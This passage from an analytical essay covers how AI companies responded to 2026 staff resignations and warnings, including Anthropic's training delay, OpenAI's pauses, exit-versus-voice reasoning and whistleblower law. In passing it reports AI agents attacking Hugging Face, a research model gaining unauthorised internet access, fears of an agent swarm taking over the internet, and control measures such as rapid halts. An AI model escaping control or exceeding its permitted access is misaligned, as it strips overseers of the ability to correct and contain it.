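Critics quickly began to examine Coxon's past. Two days after his thread, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Most of the criticism concerned Coxon's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. Many of its members work on AI safety or fund it.

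The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the most careful version of this attack in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepted that Coxon was technically gifted and that his fear seemed "heartfelt", but objected to how the media had told the story. In most reports, a programmer became alarmed by his own work and left. Goertzel wrote that Coxon had belonged to an organised group that shared his fears before he joined either company, and had chosen, with the group's help, when to speak.

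This is an accusation of knowledge bias, which giving up shares does little to answer. If Coxon expected a catastrophe before he worked at an AI company, his three years there are weaker evidence than they would be if he had arrived as a sceptic.

However, Coxon's claim that people at AI companies privately fear extinction doesn't depend on when he began to fear it himself, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed the claim. Critics who call them believers too would be conceding that such beliefs are common among the people who work on safety at Anthropic.

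Other critics questioned whether Coxon had acted alone. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares for interviews that coincided with the thread. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the Pirate Wires post to the forum Free Republic under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

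Getting help with interviews is not unusual for a man with a hundred million readers, and the atomic scientists' campaign had an office manager who coached its speakers. The more serious part of the report is that Coxon had said he was not working with any third party. If that was false, it would damage him more than belonging to any movement, because he is asking people to take his word about what colleagues say in private. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and a firm could have been hired after the thread took off, which wouldn't show that anyone had planned it.

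The attacks moved beyond Coxon that same week, when a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's concern for animals. It named Amodei as one of the people who built the network, although he has said he is not a member. It also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without tying them to him directly. A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" by the movement.

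The memo resembles the boundary-work that Gieryn described, except that it places the warners outside mainstream America instead of outside science. A reader who accepts it doesn't have to think about how AI systems behave. Its accusation is also hard to combine with the suspicion that companies want regulation for their own benefit, because it portrays Amodei as a zealot who would sacrifice American industry to his principles rather than as a cunning businessman. Both accusations could be partly true of one company, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

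Defenders of the warners replied with a similar argument. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) wrote that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks to keep AI unregulated. He conceded that many groups warning about AI risk were also well funded.

None of this shows whether the attacks changed what voters thought of Coxon. Concern about AI was still high in early October, but people can dislike Coxon and still worry about AI. The memo may not have needed to persuade voters. Curi and Caputo reported that its author had drafted it with Trump in mind, and that White House officials had advised against a meeting with Amodei months earlier because he was "a little too weird" for the president.

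## How do AI companies respond when their own staff warn?

The harshest attacks on Coxon came from politicians and commentators, while Anthropic's reply was mild. An employer rarely needs to attack a critic in public, because it controls the critic's job, shares and access to information. The company can also reassure the public, or accept the warning and change its practices.

### Separation

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The paper warned that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the text they learn from, and write so fluently that people mistake the result for understanding. That November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.

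Gebru replied by email, asking who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal mailing list, criticising Google's record on diversity and telling colleagues that their efforts to improve it were pointless. On 2 December Google answered that it could not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation. It ended her employment immediately because it thought parts of her email to the mailing list were unacceptable from a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

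Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that Timnit Gebru's paper on the risks of large language models had reached internal reviewers a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it left out recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for how Gebru's departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company, but he did not say that Google had fired her.

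Google could fairly read Gebru's first email as an ultimatum, but she had proposed to discuss a leaving date, and Google chose that same day. The missing citations are a weak explanation, since she and her co-authors could have added them in a revision. Her email about diversity is a better explanation, but it makes the case hard to classify, because Google may have been punishing a manager for criticizing its workplace as much as for warning about its technology. Either way, she lost her job even though her warning was narrow and well within her expertise.

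### Contractual silence

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring without signing, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

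Sam Altman responded within a day, saying that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. He may have signed them without reading closely, but former employees had no reason to assume that OpenAI would never use that power. Within a week of Vox's first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce their promises of silence unless the company had made the same promise to them, and said it was removing the clause from its exit papers.

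This is one of the few cases here in which publicity clearly caused a change. The complaint concerned a document that journalists could print, and OpenAI could fix it easily. Nobody can count the warnings that the agreements had already prevented. A few weeks later, the employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter asked all AI companies to give up such agreements.

### Reassurance

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that OpenAI's approach of looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits,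 urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This does not answer Robinson, who had already said that OpenAI improves its safeguards but objected that it does so after something goes wrong. The company could have argued that learning from small failures prevents large ones, or that nobody yet knows enough about AI to specify safe operation in advance, as engineers can for a reactor. Either argument would have addressed his objection, but a general assurance is safer for a company because critics can't easily prove it false.

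Robinson is a strong witness because he wrote the documents that OpenAI used to reassure the public, so he knew what they left out. J. Nathan Matias, who admires him and called him principled and pragmatic, thought it significant that such a man had decided the problem was "too endemic to solve from the inside" (Matias, 2026). But a claim about culture is harder to check than one about a contract. Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, and another employee could sincerely dispute that judgement. His comparison with the nuclear industry is also a little generous to that industry, given how the Atomic Energy Commission treated its own dissenters.

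### Agreement

Anthropic responded to Coxon partly by agreeing with him. Hubinger said so on the first day, and four days after the resignation Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower gains in capability. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, since he feared that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

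Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei also wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. So he still rejected that year's pause letter, but adopted part of what it proposed.

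Amodei may have started writing the essay before Coxon resigned, since four days is a short time to write a plan like this. The essay's title and central phrase come from *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees that has since grown to 1,386 signers. Amodei had signed it in July, and he linked to it. The statement is therefore more likely than Coxon's thread to have shaped the essay, though Amodei may have held the same views all along.

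In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but argued that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an interest in a slowdown that applies to everyone, since it keeps the others behind. Boundary-work theory also suggests that a company would take over a warning to keep control of the problem, but the theory fits only partly here. Amodei was offering to let outsiders watch his staff at work, and in November he called for a government power to block training, which would limit the company's autonomy.

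Even agreeing with the warnings in public carries a legal risk for companies. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they supply, because customers usually end up with worse products or higher prices. The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not normally enough.

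The lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint safety plans, including agreements like those Coxon had mentioned. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A company that slows down alone avoids this legal problem but bears the whole commercial cost.

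### Changes in practice

The companies also changed some of their practices. To judge whether a warning caused a change, one can ask what happened just before it, whether the change matches what the warner wanted, and what else might explain it.

| Change | What came before | Was a warning the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Not Coxon's, which came three weeks later |
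| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet | The incident is explanation enough |
| OpenAI starts assessments by outside researchers on its premises, announced 16 November | Amodei's proposal, and a White House accord that favoured similar steps | Possibly, but indirectly |
| OpenAI publishes a new account of its safety measures, 18 November | The two pauses and Robinson's essay | Perhaps in part |
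| Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model, 30 November | Departures, protests and its stock market listing | Possibly, but the company names no trigger |

OpenAI's pauses look like responses to events, but a warning could have made the company more ready to stop. The September pause was broader than the one in August, even though the incident behind it sounds less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have been more cautious after a month of public alarm, or it may have learned from what happened in July. Its policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cites the company's investigations of the Hugging Face attack and of other misbehaviour by its models as evidence that the industry needs stronger standards.

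The November account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures correspond closely to what happened in the September incident. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, documents that use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use, and it requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Nuclear regulators have long used safety cases, so this part resembles what Robinson had asked for six weeks earlier. Robinson and his former colleagues had probably been recommending similar things already, since a company is unlikely to have designed such a system in six weeks because of one essay.

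According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the outside assessors come from four organisations, including METR, which evaluates how dangerous AI systems are. The rules for their visits provide for discussions with employees, so a worried researcher may be able to tell someone who does not report to OpenAI's managers. How useful this is depends on how freely the assessors can publish what they hear.

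### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision, which Amodei said was meant to hold Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety".

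No incident explains Anthropic's delay, so pressure from critics is a more plausible cause than it was at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. But the company had also been saying since September that it wanted to slow down, and it would have looked insincere if it had done nothing. This evidence does not show whether the delay was a response to warnings or whether Amodei would have made the same decision anyway.

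Amodei presented the delay as a sacrifice, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. The rise doesn't establish that caution sells, as the sales-pitch theory would suggest, because rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and buyers who believed them might have wanted the shares for that reason.

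In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Their model found that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because only the training run stops. Researchers keep improving their methods, so the next model starts later but with better methods.

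That figure doesn't measure what Amodei was addressing. If thieves are likely to try to steal the weights, six weeks of security work could matter a great deal, even if the model is ready almost as soon as it would have been otherwise. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models. That may matter more than the delay. But the delay gives society almost no extra time to write laws.

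Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran both waits through the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in this model his proposals would add far less time than that. Both estimates depend on the same group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so they are not independent.

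The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher, having compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be proposing that it slow to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected that figure to 85. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

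### Leaving or staying

An employee who thinks the company's response is inadequate has to decide whether to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard analysis of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Exit clearly shows dissatisfaction but gives managers little information about what is wrong. Voice can explain the problem, but it takes effort and managers may ignore it. The threat of exit makes voice more effective, yet if the people who care most leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman thought that loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organisation, keeps such people there long enough to speak up.

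In an open letter published in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged researchers to leave AI companies. Bengio (2026) wrote that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he distrusted the reasons people give themselves for staying, because he had once dismissed colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved. He quoted Coxon's description of an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among staff who thought the race would continue whatever they did.

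Bengio's admission that he deceived himself for years lends his letter credibility because it reflects badly on him. But last year he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter invites readers to work for organisations like it. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. The nonprofit could therefore gain staff if readers follow his moral advice, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

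Amodei (2026) made the best-known case for staying in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company at the front raises its rivals' standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". As an example, he wrote that when candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the top on safety while also racing to superintelligence draws its rivals into both races. Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up.

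Amodei's example supports Bengio more than Amodei may have intended. If companies change their practices because they lose a few candidates, they should also notice safety researchers who leave and say why. But companies change to attract candidates who are choosing between them. Bengio is asking people to leave all the companies, and a company has less reason to improve if improving won't bring them back. Each departure may also hurt a company less than it used to, because AI now does a growing share of the research.

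Hirschman saw another difficulty in organisations whose products harm everyone. Someone who stops buying a bad car escapes it, but someone who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. Employees may therefore stay to prevent the worst, and staying seems more necessary to them as the organisation gets worse. Hirschman thought this could keep people there long after they should have left. It is also a fairly good description of the mood that Coxon reported. An employee could guard against staying too long by writing down in advance which company actions would make them resign, and showing the list to a friend.

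Some people have found a position between exit and voice. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Coxon's resignation had made him want to explain himself sooner. METR is one of OpenAI's new assessors, so a researcher who leaves one company for METR may be able to examine another from within. This route is open only while companies let assessors in, and there are few such jobs.

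In September, resigning and speaking up from inside worked best together. Coxon's departure attracted attention, and Hubinger's agreement was persuasive because he still worked at Anthropic. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had already left, nobody inside could have confirmed what he said about his colleagues.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they offer little protection to a researcher who thinks a legal project could kill everyone. California protects employees who tell the authorities or a manager about a suspected violation. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud, which could include a company lying to investors about its safety work. This protection has become more relevant to Anthropic now that it has public shareholders.

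California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act, or using contracts to stop them from reporting one. The same protections apply to reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the response.

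The protection has three important limits:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining and probably would not have qualified, while Robinson probably would have.
- The report must go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with the power to act. A post on X or an essay in The Atlantic doesn't count.
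- The danger must be specific. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is too general, and so, very likely, is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade.

Gebru's paper would have failed for a different reason, because bias and energy use are not catastrophic risks under the act.

In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so staff can report a failure to do so as a breach. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But a researcher in San Francisco would probably still depend on American law for protection against being fired.

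The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill part of the gap. It would protect workers who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not it is illegal, and it would stop companies from using contracts to take that right away. The protection would not be limited to safety staff. Congress had not passed the bill by early October 2026. Protecting employees who speak out is not among the five principles in Amodei's outline for federal legislation.

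One reason not to protect every public warning is that an employee who proves a model is dangerous might also reveal how to misuse or steal it. Bot Mutiny mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether a company in such a case is enforcing sensible security or getting rid of critics, and the same disclosure could be both a leak and a warning. Protecting reports to a regulator avoids much of this problem, if the regulator has staff who can understand them.

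But many insider warnings reveal no secrets and allege no crime. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, he revealed nothing that would help someone steal the company's technology. He also told the public instead of an official, so SB 53 would not have protected him if Anthropic had fired him for it.
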